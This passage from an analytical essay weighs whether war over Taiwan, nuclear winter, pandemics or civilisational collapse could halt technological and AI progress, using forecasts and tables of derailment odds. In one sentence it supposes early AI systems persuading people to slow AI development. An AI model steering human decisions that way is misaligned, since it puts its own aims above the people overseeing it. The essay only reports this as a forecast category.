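The evidence from West Germany, Olson's own example, is weaker. Eichengreen and Ritschl (2008), in *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s*, find little support for the idea that a shake-up of institutions caused the country's rapid growth, and attribute more of it to recovery from the shock of the war and its aftermath. Paqué, in *The Causes of Post-War Slumps and Miracles*, argues that West Germany's break with its old institutions was much less complete than Olson assumed. For example,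 the US occupation authorities let people open a workshop without a master craftsman's certificate, but in 1953 the West German parliament made the certificate compulsory again.

Economic historians' reaction to Olson's book has been "decidedly mixed", according to Heckelman's *Explaining the rain*. Defeat probably helps most when the victors deliberately abolish old privileges and stay long enough to prevent their return. War can also create new obstacles. New York's rent controls began as a wartime measure in 1943 and still cover some apartments.

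### A war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan is probably the non-nuclear war that most threatens technology today. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors, usually estimated at around 90%. Nearly all of them come from one company, TSMC, which manufactures chips that Nvidia, Apple and many other firms design.

TSMC has been making advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024, so Taiwan's share is likely to fall. But the company began mass production of its newest generation in Taiwan at the end of 2025, and most of the work of joining AI processors to their memory also takes place there. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States can also make advanced processors, but in much smaller quantities. Most of the memory comes from South Korea, which a wider war could also reach.

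China could halt Taiwan's chip production without attacking the factories, by blockading the island's fuel supply. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy and generates nearly half of its electricity from gas, but it stores only enough gas for about 11 days. It closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. In December 2025, China's armed forces practised blockading Taiwan's main ports. In a blockade, Taiwan's government could burn more coal and give chip factories priority, but the factories use so much power that it would soon have to choose between them and other users.

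TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan need a steady supply of chemicals, spare parts and technical help from Japan, Europe and the United States. Mark Liu, then the company's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make the factories inoperable by cutting off this supply. Making a chip takes about three months and more than 1,000 steps, so even a short interruption can ruin many unfinished chips. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

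In 2021 Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that other countries would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace Taiwan's contract chipmaking. Three years still seems about right as a minimum, because TSMC took longer than that to get from the start of construction to mass production at its first Arizona factory, even with help from experienced engineers it sent from Taiwan.

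The supply of machines suggests a similar timescale. TSMC said in 2024 that it owned 56% of the world's extreme ultraviolet machines, or roughly 150 of them. ASML, which makes them, ships about 50 a year, so replacing TSMC's would take its entire output for three years. Rebuilding would take longer if Taiwan's engineers were dead, trapped on the island or working for China, because other companies would have to discover for themselves much of what those engineers know.

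The United States faced a comparable shortage in 1942, when Japan cut off almost all of its natural rubber. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* describes how the shortage hurt both productivity and the armed forces, even though many people had foreseen the danger. Within about three years, new factories were making enough synthetic rubber to meet most of the country's needs. Advanced chips are much harder to make than rubber, but a government at war would probably pay almost any price for them.

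Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, in its first year, and that a blockade without a war would cost about 5%. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or any military response. These estimates depend heavily on how long the conflict lasts and which countries join it. But even a 10% loss is far smaller than the fall in US output during the Depression, when industrial research kept growing.

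War would set AI back more than most technologies, because AI depends so heavily on new chips. If AI computing power was growing 2.5-fold a year and a war stopped that growth for three years, developers would end up with about a sixteenth of the computing power they would otherwise have had. IFP put the effect of a similar gap in computing power between US and Chinese laboratories at about 13 months, so a delay of one to three years seems a reasonable guess, or more if rebuilding went badly.

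Wars have already damaged parts of this supply chain without stopping AI or chipmaking. Before 2022, Ukraine made about half of the purified neon that chip factories use in their lasers. Ukraine's two main producers stopped work after Russia invaded, but chipmakers managed by using stockpiles, recycling neon and buying from other suppliers. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions, which they could do because most of the world's data centres were far from the fighting.

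A war between the United States and China could also divide science, as the First World War did. Each country would probably restrict what its researchers published and exclude people born in the other, so both would lose ideas and skilled staff. A complete separation would be harder than in 1914 because researchers can now share a paper worldwide in seconds. But the two countries now lead so many fields that few scientists in either could avoid relying on the other's work.

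### What a war would need to halt progress

Even the Second World War, which killed about 3% of the world's population, did not come close to halting technological progress. The US mainland was almost untouched, but the Soviet Union lost about 27 million people, roughly one in seven. It still tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and launched the first satellite in 1957. Spies and captured German engineers helped, but Soviet scientists and engineers did most of the work.

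The United States and China together fund more than half of the world's research. If a war permanently ended all research in both countries and the other 43% kept growing as before, technology in the growth model would eventually be about 21 years behind where it would otherwise have been. It would still advance by about 55% over the next 50 years, compared with 95% without the war. The real loss would be larger, because the two countries produce so much of the leading work that others build on, but progress would still be long delayed rather than halted.

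A war would halt technological progress only if it disabled every leading research region at about the same time, including Europe, Japan and South Korea as well as the United States and China. Otherwise, scientists in the surviving regions would carry on and take in refugees from the others. The war would also have to kill or scatter most of the people who know how to do research, and prevent universities from training replacements for decades. If it destroyed only buildings and machines, the survivors could probably replace most of them within 10 or 20 years.

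Conventional weapons are poorly suited to disabling every research region in the world. Germany put jet fighters and ballistic missiles into service in 1944, under some of the heaviest bombing in history. A modern conventional war would also use up missiles and aircraft quickly, and these would become harder to replace as the countries fighting it wrecked each other's industry. They would probably run out of weapons long before they had done that much damage.

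## Whether a global catastrophe would end progress or postpone it

A large nuclear war or an extreme pandemic might reach every region that does research, which a conventional war probably could not do. Either of those disasters could cause a global collapse, which Bostrom notes has never happened. Progress would then depend on whether the survivors could rebuild.

### Why past collapses stayed local

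Earlier societies collapsed separately mainly because they depended so little on one another. Most people ate food grown nearby, and no ruler had a weapon that could damage every continent. When the Western Roman Empire broke up in the fifth century, its eastern half carried on, as did Persia, India and China. Scholars in Constantinople and later Baghdad preserved Greek mathematics and medicine, and western Europeans eventually learned them again.

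Bostrom argues that a collapse might now be global because new threats such as nuclear war could reach everyone and because distant countries have come to rely on each other. History is weak evidence against such a collapse, because large nuclear arsenals have existed for only about 70 years.

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity (Roman, *Theories and Models*). He argues that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers and infrastructure. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less, until the society uses so much of its resources to run itself that it has few left for a crisis. Tainter counts research among these investments, so his theory fits the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. But falling returns do not have to end in collapse, because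 a society could stop adding complexity when it is no longer worthwhile, and stagnate.

Luke Kemp, who studies global risks at Cambridge, puts more weight on inequality. He calls large, unequal societies "Goliaths" and said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that three conditions help them form: people depend on food that is easy to see, steal and store, such as grain; a small group can monopolise the best weapons; and the land is hard to leave. Farmers in Papua New Guinea took up agriculture early, but their main crops spoiled quickly and they never formed a state.

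In Kemp's account, as summarised in Jehn's *The people's history of collapse* (2025), rulers take more and more from everyone else, and the resulting inequality breeds corruption and rivalry within the elite. The weakened state then collapses when a drought, invasion or other shock hits. The Kirkus review of *Goliath's Curse* quotes Kemp's estimate that states last 326 years on average and the largest ones only 155. Technology usually lasts much longer, because the end of a state is often just a change of rulers.

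Kemp argues that many ordinary people were better off after a collapse, citing in part skeletons that show they grew taller. A reader of Jehn's summary objects that people may have grown taller because disease spreads less in a sparser population, even if they had fewer goods. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be worse, since people now have nuclear weapons and can't easily return to a simpler economy. The College of Europe's library description of Kemp's book, *Goliath's curse*, calls a future collapse probably "irreversible". Earlier collapses are poor evidence for that, because new states usually formed later in the same regions. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* suggests that past collapses are a poor guide to the future in general.

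During the Late Bronze Age collapse, around 1200 BC, fires destroyed the palaces of Mycenaean Greece, and the Greeks lost a script called Linear B (The Tyee, 2025). Palace scribes seem to have been almost the only people who used it, mostly to list goods, rations and workers. Once the palaces had gone, nobody needed the lists or trained new scribes. The Greeks apparently had no writing for about 400 years, until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet. Nobody could read Linear B again until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952.

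After the Mycenaean palaces collapsed around 1200 BC, Greeks kept farming and making pottery, which households needed, and smiths learned to make iron tools. Writing disappeared because only the palaces had used it, and the Greeks regained it centuries later by adapting the Phoenician alphabet. Much of today's advanced technology also depends on large institutions, and after a global collapse there would be no intact society from which survivors could relearn it.

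### From soot to famine

A nuclear war could cause famine in countries far from any explosion. The bombs would set cities on fire, and if the fires merged into a firestorm, hot air could carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would absorb sunlight, warm the air around it and rise further, so it could stay up for years. The ground would receive less sunlight and cool, rainfall would decrease, and crops would grow too slowly or die of frost.

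Jehn's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* (2026) reviews the research on this chain of events. The best-known famine estimates come from Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), who combined climate simulations with models of crops and fisheries. The figures below assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. The first two rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war between Russia and the United States and its allies.

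| Soot, million tonnes | Weapons | Largest fall in crop calories | Direct deaths | Deaths from hunger within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | About 7% | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | Up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | About 90% | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the worst case, about 1 billion of the model's 6.7 billion people survive, roughly as many as were alive in 1800. Australia fares unusually well in the simulations because its wheat keeps growing, but it does only about 1% of the world's research. If research stopped everywhere else, progress would nearly stop, as it does in the growth model when research is cut by 99%.

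People could prevent many of these deaths. Xia and colleagues calculate that even with 47 million tonnes of soot there would be enough food for everyone if countries shared it equally, households wasted none and people ate all the crops now grown for animals. Jehn cites work by Rivers and colleagues (2024) suggesting that continued trade and rapid adaptation might prevent nearly all the famine deaths even in a severe nuclear winter. Farmers could move hardy crops to warmer regions, for example, and coastal countries could grow seaweed.

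World food stocks would last only about nine months, and governments might well hoard what they had. In 2007 and 2008 several countries restricted rice exports to protect their own supplies, and the price roughly tripled although the world had enough rice.

### The dispute over soot

Researchers disagree most about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two groups that studied such a war. Mills and colleagues, at universities and a civilian research centre, concluded that it would cause a global nuclear winter. Reisner and colleagues, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, found much smaller effects on the climate.

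Other scientists objected that the fire in the Los Alamos simulation was too weak. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), Reisner and colleagues agree that the fire did not become a firestorm, but argue that firestorms are unlikely in the centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. They had also left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, and they accept that this needs more research.

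That heat pushes smoke higher. Tarshish and Romps found in 2022 that leaving it out of simulations makes a large difference, and advised against using dry simulations to study firestorms. Their result weakens the Los Alamos case if firestorms form, but it doesn't show whether they would. Neither do the two atomic bombings, since Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki did not.

Scientists' conclusions have also tended to match their employers' interests. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate*, observes that university and civilian scientists mostly predict severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories doubt it. If nuclear winter is real, even a successful first strike could starve the country that launched it, which would make the laboratories' weapons less useful. This overlap of interests and conclusions is a reason to check the work carefully, but it isn't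 evidence about how cities burn. Jehn notes that outsiders cannot easily get the Los Alamos data and code. The case for severe cooling also has a weakness, since it comes from a small number of researchers who often reuse the same simulations.

The University of Exeter's more recent *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* reports that a small nuclear war on that border would cool the Northern Hemisphere by about 1°C in the first year and Russia by about 5°C, with effects lasting roughly six years. The study used a different climate model, which makes the link from soot to cooling more credible. But a climate model can't show how much soot a burning city would produce.

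*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), written by a US National Academies committee at the request of Congress, reviews the whole chain but includes no modelling of its own. It identifies the fires and the human response as the most uncertain parts, and does not estimate how many people would die. The largest war it proposes for future study involves 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Xia's worst case. The committee thought countries would be more likely to use about half of their weapons than all of them.

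The figure of 5 billion deaths therefore looks more like a high estimate than a central one. It assumes a very large war, a lot of soot and no food trade. But it leaves out the loss of fertiliser, fuel and electricity, which could cause hunger even if soot didn't block the sunlight.

### Covid-19 and a much worse pandemic

Covid-19 is a useful example of how a mild global catastrophe affects research. It killed around 15 million people in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2% of the world's population. Many laboratories closed in the spring of 2020. That April, senior scientists in the United States and Europe reported working 54 hours a week, down from 61. Their hours had mostly recovered by January 2021, but they had started fewer new projects, so some of the damage would appear only later.

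Research spending in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose by nearly 2% in 2020 despite the COVID-19 pandemic, while output fell by more than 4%. Britain authorised a vaccine less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The previous record for developing a vaccine, set with mumps, was about four years. Researchers could move so quickly partly because they had worked on the underlying methods for decades.

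Supply chains took longer to recover. World trade in goods fell by about 5% in 2020 and passed its 2019 level the next year, but some shortages lasted well into 2022. Carmakers had cancelled chip orders when sales fell and could not get enough chips when buyers returned, so they built millions fewer cars.

Most people of working age survived Covid-19, so electricity, water and food supplies kept running. A pandemic would probably have to interrupt these services to halt progress. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, one of the experts in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse*, has described a "wildfire" pandemic, so contagious and lethal that essential workers die or refuse to leave home. Hunger and dirty water would then kill many people the virus had missed. Esvelt also warns of a "stealth" pandemic, which would infect most of the world before anyone noticed it was deadly.

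The disease would also have to reach every major research region, but islands could close their borders, as New Zealand did in 2020. Bostrom notes that humanity could survive even a disease that killed everyone it infected if some groups isolated themselves in time. If 95% of people died, about 400 million would remain, including perhaps 450,000 researchers. In the growth model, a permanent 95% cut in research causes a delay of 75 years. That assumes the surviving researchers could keep working, but many would probably have to grow food.

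Societies have come through very deadly epidemics. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century. Europe's population took about two centuries to recover, but its technology kept advancing, and Johannes Gutenberg was printing books about 100 years after the plague arrived. A village that lost half its people could still farm, but a modern power grid might not keep running after similar losses.

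European diseases, together with conquest and forced labour, killed up to 90% of the population of the Americas. The Inca state collapsed, and nobody can now fully read the knotted cords its officials used to keep accounts.

A pandemic would leave buildings, machines and libraries intact and would not block sunlight, so recovery should be easier than after a nuclear war that killed as many people.

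### What recovery would require

**Population and food.** Humanity could probably survive the loss of nearly everyone. Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020) considers a catastrophe that kills 99.99% of people, wrecks infrastructure and temporarily changes the climate. Rodriguez thinks extinction would still be fairly unlikely, because hundreds of thousands of survivors could live on leftover food until they could return to traditional farming. In theory, nine months of food for 8 billion people would feed 800,000 for 7,500 years. Most of it would rot or be out of reach, but survivors would need only a tiny fraction.

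The philosopher William MacAskill is optimistic about recovery from a disaster that kills 99% of people. The 80 million survivors would be about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have modern tools and books, and some would be engineers or chemists. The population would return to 8 billion in about 460 years if it grew by 1% a year, or in about 4,600 years at 0.1%, which is closer to the rate before modern medicine. The survivors could start to industrialise long before then, since Britain did so with fewer than 10 million people.

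Libraries on every continent hold printed copies of most basic science and engineering, so a catastrophe would be unlikely to destroy them all. Decay is a bigger threat, because hard drives usually fail within decades and cheap paper crumbles within a century or two. Survivors would have to copy whatever they wanted to keep.

Books also leave out much of what skilled workers know. Around 2000 the US government needed a material code-named Fogbank to refurbish nuclear warheads, but had stopped making it years before. It had kept some records and built a new plant, but few experienced workers remained. Engineers took years to discover that the original process had depended on an impurity nobody had known was important. Rebuilding a chip industry would involve thousands of such problems.

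Industry first grew with the help of easily reached coal, much of which is now gone. MacAskill worries that this would make it much harder to industrialise again after a collapse. Toby Ord counts a collapse without recovery as an existential catastrophe, but he is less worried about coal. He argues that abandoned mines and stockpiles would make it easier to get than it was in the eighteenth century. That may be too hopeful, since abandoned mines tend to flood. Steam engines were first used to pump water out of mines, and they burned a lot of coal doing it.

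Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilisation, thinks people could recover without much coal or oil, though with difficulty, by using water power and charcoal. Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal. The economic historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that replacing the coal used in England and Wales in 1850 would have taken about 48 million acres of woodland, which is more than their total area and about 2.7 acres per person. At the same rate, 80 million survivors would need only about 2% of the world's present forests. A shortage of coal would be less of a problem for a small population, although cutting and moving the wood would take a great deal of labour.

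Metals would probably be easier to get than they were the first time. Ruined cities would contain huge amounts of refined steel, copper and aluminium that people could melt down, though much of the steel would eventually rust.

Recovery would depend partly on political order, because people rarely build mines or universities if they expect someone to seize them. Haydn Belfield, who studies global risks, thinks a collapse without recovery is unlikely but can't be ruled out. He is more concerned about which political systems would dominate a recovered world. A secretive military regime might rebuild weapons factories long before it allowed open science. Survivors might also blame technology for the catastrophe and choose not to redevelop it.

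The estimated recovery time depends mainly on how far society falls. *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn 2024) estimates that returning from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn allows 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to build a society like medieval England and 500 to industrialise. If society fell only to a pre-industrial level, recovery would take about 500 years.

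These figures are based on how long each step took in the past, when people had no earlier industrial society to learn from. China, by contrast, cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, using technology that other countries had already developed. Survivors with good libraries but no foreign suppliers might need between 50 and 500 years.

The estimates could also be too short, because they assume that conditions are favourable and that each step happens at all. Modern humans existed for nearly 200,000 years before they took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution arguably began independently only once. Jehn thinks humanity is likely to recover to a pre-industrial society if the planet is still in reasonable condition, but is unsure about the final step to an industrial one.

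### Whether collapse could repeat forever

Bostrom considers whether civilisation could collapse and be rebuilt forever. Something would have to make every advanced civilisation collapse, whatever its institutions, without any of them learning to prevent it and without ever killing everyone. Bostrom thinks such a precise balance is unlikely to last. After many millennia, humanity would probably have died out, built a civilisation that endured, or changed into something with far greater abilities.

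This argument assumes that each new civilisation has a reasonable chance of ending the cycle. Suppose that each one has a 10% chance of becoming stable and a 5% chance of dying out. The chance that the cycle is still going after n civilisations is then

0.85ⁿ,

which is about 4% after 20 of them. In the long run, humanity has a two-thirds chance of reaching stability and a one-third chance of extinction.

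The result can be very different if each attempt is harder than the last, for example because earlier civilisations used up the best fuel and ores. Suppose that the chance of becoming stable starts at 10% and halves each time, and that nobody dies out. The chance of never becoming stable is

(1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.025)… ≈ 81%.

Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds only if the chance of success does not fall too quickly. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* separates the present period of danger, which began with nuclear weapons in 1945, from later periods when humanity has regained dangerous technology after a serious setback. This matters because a civilisation's odds could be quite different on its second attempt.

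Assuming that the chance of recovery halves with each collapse is probably too pessimistic. Forests grow back, much of the metal stays in the ruins, and later civilisations could learn from the records of earlier ones. If resources did keep running down, people would eventually be unable to rebuild industry, and the cycle would end with humanity stuck at a pre-industrial level.

A global catastrophe could halt progress for decades or even thousands of years without ending it. To end progress, it would have to kill everyone or leave the survivors unable or unwilling ever to rebuild. Damage to the climate, a lack of usable energy or a rejection of technology might prevent rebuilding, but only if it held back every surviving group for as long as humanity lasted.

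## How likely each kind of interruption is

Forecasters seldom give separate odds for regulation, war, pandemics and depression. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives odds for each. It estimates a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. That estimate now looks far too low, but the essay's odds of interruption are still useful because they cover ordinary obstacles as well as extreme ones.

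### Five ways to miss a date

The essay multiplies ten probabilities. Five are for technical and industrial steps, such as inventing the algorithms and making enough chips, and their product is about 1.1%. The other five are the chances of avoiding a "derailment", meaning anything that delays the technology past the date.

| Possible derailment | Chance of avoiding it, 2043 | Chance of avoiding it, 2100 |
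|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | 90% |
| Delay caused by AI | 90% | 95% |
| War | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depression | 95% | 98% |
| All five | 38% | 72% |

Delay caused by AI means that early AI systems either slow progress themselves or persuade people to slow it.

The chance of avoiding all five until 2043 is

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.38,

so at least one derailment happens in 62% of cases. Regulation or AI-caused delay derails the technology in 37% of cases (1 − 0.70 × 0.90), and war, pandemic or depression does so in 40% (1 − 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95). These add up to more than 62% because some cases include both. A depression could also count as an ordinary shortage of capital. In that case the figures swap, to 40% for ordinary obstacles and 37% for extreme ones.

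If these odds are right, a forecaster who assumes there will be no war, pandemic or depression excludes only about half of the risk of missing the date, and must still allow a 37% chance of missing it.

Derailments contributed little to the essay's very low answer, however. Without them it would have been 1.1% instead of 0.4%.

### Where the odds came from

The estimated chance that war derails the technology is 30%. This is a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 multiplied by a 75% chance that the war causes a long enough delay. The second number is below 100% because the war could stay limited or start too late to matter.

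Most of the 40% comes from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In July 2021, six superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) gave a median 14% chance of a conflict there killing at least 100 people within five years. If the risk stays the same, the chance over 15 years is 1 − 0.86³, or 36%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also used polls in which about 8% of international relations experts predicted a conflict within a year. Treating that as an 8% yearly risk gives 71% over 15 years. This step is weak because the share of experts who expect a war is not the probability of one.

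They expected rapid AI progress to make war much more likely, since a country that was falling behind might attack, but this adds little to their 40% total. Without rapid AI progress, they leaned towards about 30% for a war over Taiwan and 10% for a global war. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 37%, and AI adds 3 percentage points. If every global war began over Taiwan, the chance would be 30%, and AI would add 10 points.

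The depression figure is based on one technology-slowing depression in about 200 years of US history, taken as a 10% chance per 20 years, and on the assumption that half of depressions would cause enough delay. One event in 200 years is statistically compatible with a chance of anywhere from under 1% to about 40% per 20 years.

The estimate for regulation has even less evidence behind it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention human cloning, nuclear power and other restrained technologies, but they acknowledge that their 70% figure is a guess. The finding that ordinary obstacles matter about as much as catastrophes therefore depends mostly on that figure, which no survey or historical frequency supports.

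### Derailment, halt and overlapping risks

A derailment of only a few years could push transformative AGI past 2043, because the essay assumes that if it came by then at all, it would probably come in the last five years before that date.

The odds for 2100 are a better guide to lasting interruptions. The chance of derailment falls from 62% to 28%, despite the much longer period, because a war or depression could delay AI by decades and it could still arrive before 2100. Only a lasting inability to build AI, or a lasting lack of interest in it, would count as derailment, which is close to a field stop for AI but not a halt.

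Multiplying the probabilities can also exaggerate the total risk. Each figure is meant to be the chance of a derailment given that the earlier ones have not happened, but the depression figure comes from the ordinary historical rate. A world that has avoided war and pandemics should be less likely to have a depression. If the five risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one would be 30%, the same as the largest single risk.

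Expert forecasts suggest that some kinds of interruption overlap. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030, and thought that an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, from 5% to 10%. The 5% already includes the chance of an invasion, so the risk without one must be about 3.3%, or a third of the risk with one. This estimate is approximate because it combines the medians of separate questions.

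The essay's odds also apply only to a world in which AI is advancing fast enough to arrive by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected regulation, war and engineered pandemics to be more likely in such a world, so their figures don't apply to technology in general.

### A shorter horizon

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect transformative AGI within 5 or 10 years to reduce the odds of derailment substantially. If an event has the same chance p of happening every year, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is

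1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A 30% chance over 20 years is therefore about 1.8% a year, which comes to 16% over ten years and 8.5% over five. The same calculation for each derailment gives:

| Derailment | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 30% | 16% | 8.5% |
| Delay caused by AI | 10% | 5% | 2.6% |
| War | 30% | 16% | 8.5% |
| Pandemics | 10% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Depression | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
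| At least one | 62% | 39% | 22% |

AI progress up to December 2026 has made the shorter horizons more relevant. The essay assumed nearly 20 years in which progress could be interrupted, but forecasts of human-level AI now centre on the 2030s. The 20-year odds may still apply to the essay's full definition, which also requires cheap robots and enough chips to run a planet-sized workforce.

Assuming a constant yearly risk is reasonable for pandemics, whose timing does not depend on AI progress, but much less so for regulation. Governments may act when AI starts to threaten many jobs or their own security, and faster progress would bring that moment forward. If regulation and AI-caused delay keep their original odds while the other three risks shrink to their five-year levels, the chance of at least one derailment is 45%, with ordinary obstacles at 37% and catastrophes at 12%. The 45% figure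 is probably too high, because laws take time to pass and a government might act too late. Even so, the sooner a technology is expected, the more its forecast depends on ordinary obstacles and the less on catastrophes.

### Newer forecasts for Taiwan

Forecasting sites have posted several questions about a Chinese attack on Taiwan. On Metaculus, which combines its users' estimates, casens (2022), in *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, asks for the chance of an invasion before the start of each year listed. Polymarket, where people bet money, has a broader question. It counts an offensive to take any inhabited island under Taiwan's control, even a small one near the Chinese coast, according to Struct's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes a question on whether China's armed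 forces will invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months.

These forecasts cover different periods, so the last column converts each to a constant yearly risk.

| Date and source | Event | Forecasters | Chance | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021, superforecasters in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Conflict with 100 or more deaths within 5 years | 6 | 14% | 3% |
| May 2023, Metaculus in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Full-scale invasion before 2035 | 264 | 40% | 4% |
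| October 2024, Williams and colleagues | Invasion by 2030 | 110 experts | 25% | About 5% |
| February 2025, Metaculus | Full-scale invasion before 2035 | 606 | 35% | 4% |
| July 2025, Metaculus | Full-scale invasion before 2035 | Not given | 41% | 5% |
| November 2025, casens on Metaculus | Full-scale invasion before 2028 | 886 | 10% | 5% |
| November 2025, casens on Metaculus | Full-scale blockade before 2030 | 90 | 40% | 12% |
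| November 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative | Invasion, blockade or attack within 6 months | Not given | 1% | 2% |
| July 2026, Polymarket price on Orrery | Offensive to take any inhabited part by the end of 2027 | 856 traders, per Struct | 13% | 9% |

Estimates of the chance of a full-scale invasion are steady at 4–5% a year, but near-term forecasts have changed more. Metaculus's estimate of the chance of an invasion before 2028 fell from 20% in July 2025 to 10% four months later.

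The figures for RAND's question and Metaculus's blockade question are hard to reconcile unless forecasters expect the danger to grow after the first few months. The Polymarket price is higher than the Metaculus invasion estimates, partly because Polymarket's criteria are easier to meet. Prices for unlikely events can also be too high, since people who bet against them must tie up a lot of money for a small gain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that interest rates alone could distort such prices by up to about 5 percentage points a year.

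US intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, as Defense News' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reports. This is some reason to prefer the lower estimates for the next year or so, though the agencies also said that China had not given up the threat of force.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of severe war at 40%, or about 2.6% a year, which is well below the newer invasion estimates. At 5% a year, the chance of an invasion within five years is 23%. If three-quarters of invasions delayed AI past its expected date, the chance of war derailing it would be 17%, twice the 8.5% in the five-year column. For war, then, the newer forecasts cancel much of the reduction in risk from a shorter horizon.

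### Nuclear war

Nuclear forecasts depend heavily on the size of the disaster being forecast. Williams and colleagues asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year. A sample of the US public said 10%.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about a much larger disaster, in which nuclear weapons killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its 169 participants forecast many risks and could earn money for persuading each other as well as for being accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the medians were:

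| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| 13 nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |

The groups were much further apart on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill everyone or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. The superforecasters put it at 0.074% and the experts at 0.55%. They seem to have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

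Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a nuclear war between great powers by 2043 at 10%. In the 2024 survey, experts gave a 5% chance of 10 million nuclear deaths by 2045, and superforecasters gave 1%. A great-power nuclear war would very likely kill that many people, so the 10% estimate looks high.

History doesn't show how likely nuclear war is. By a common statistical rule, if something has not happened in n years, its yearly risk is unlikely to be above 3/n. No nuclear war has followed the bombings of 1945, so the upper limit is about 3.7% a year, or more than 50% over 20 years, and any lower risk also fits the record. Some participants in the tournament used this rule, while others counted the Cold War's false alarms and guessed how often each kind would lead to war.

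### Pandemics and AI regulation

The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a pandemic killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 1.8%. They attributed slightly more of this risk to natural diseases than to engineered ones.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that pandemics derail transformative AGI by 2043 at about 10%, split evenly between natural and engineered diseases. They based the natural 5% partly on a study implying a 1% yearly risk of a pandemic as deadly as the 1918 influenza, or 18% over 20 years. But about 30 forecasters on Sanders's tournament team gave a median of only 3% for a natural pandemic that killed at least 1% of humanity by 2050. Both estimates can be right only if milder pandemics could also derail AGI, but research spending in rich countries kept growing through Covid-19, so 5% is probably too high.

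AI regulation is much harder to forecast. A prediction market needs an outcome that everyone can check, such as whether a particular bill becomes law by a particular date. But a law can pass without delaying AI, and a government can delay AI without a new law, for example by refusing permits for data centres. The market odds on a single bill are therefore weak evidence of whether regulation will delay AI past a given year. There is no well-supported number to replace the essay's 30%.

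### How far to trust long-range forecasts

The tournament's early results don't help much in choosing between superforecasters and experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well and that both clearly beat educated members of the public. Both groups also underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to doubt forecasts from 2022 that assumed slow AI progress, including estimates of how AI might affect other risks.

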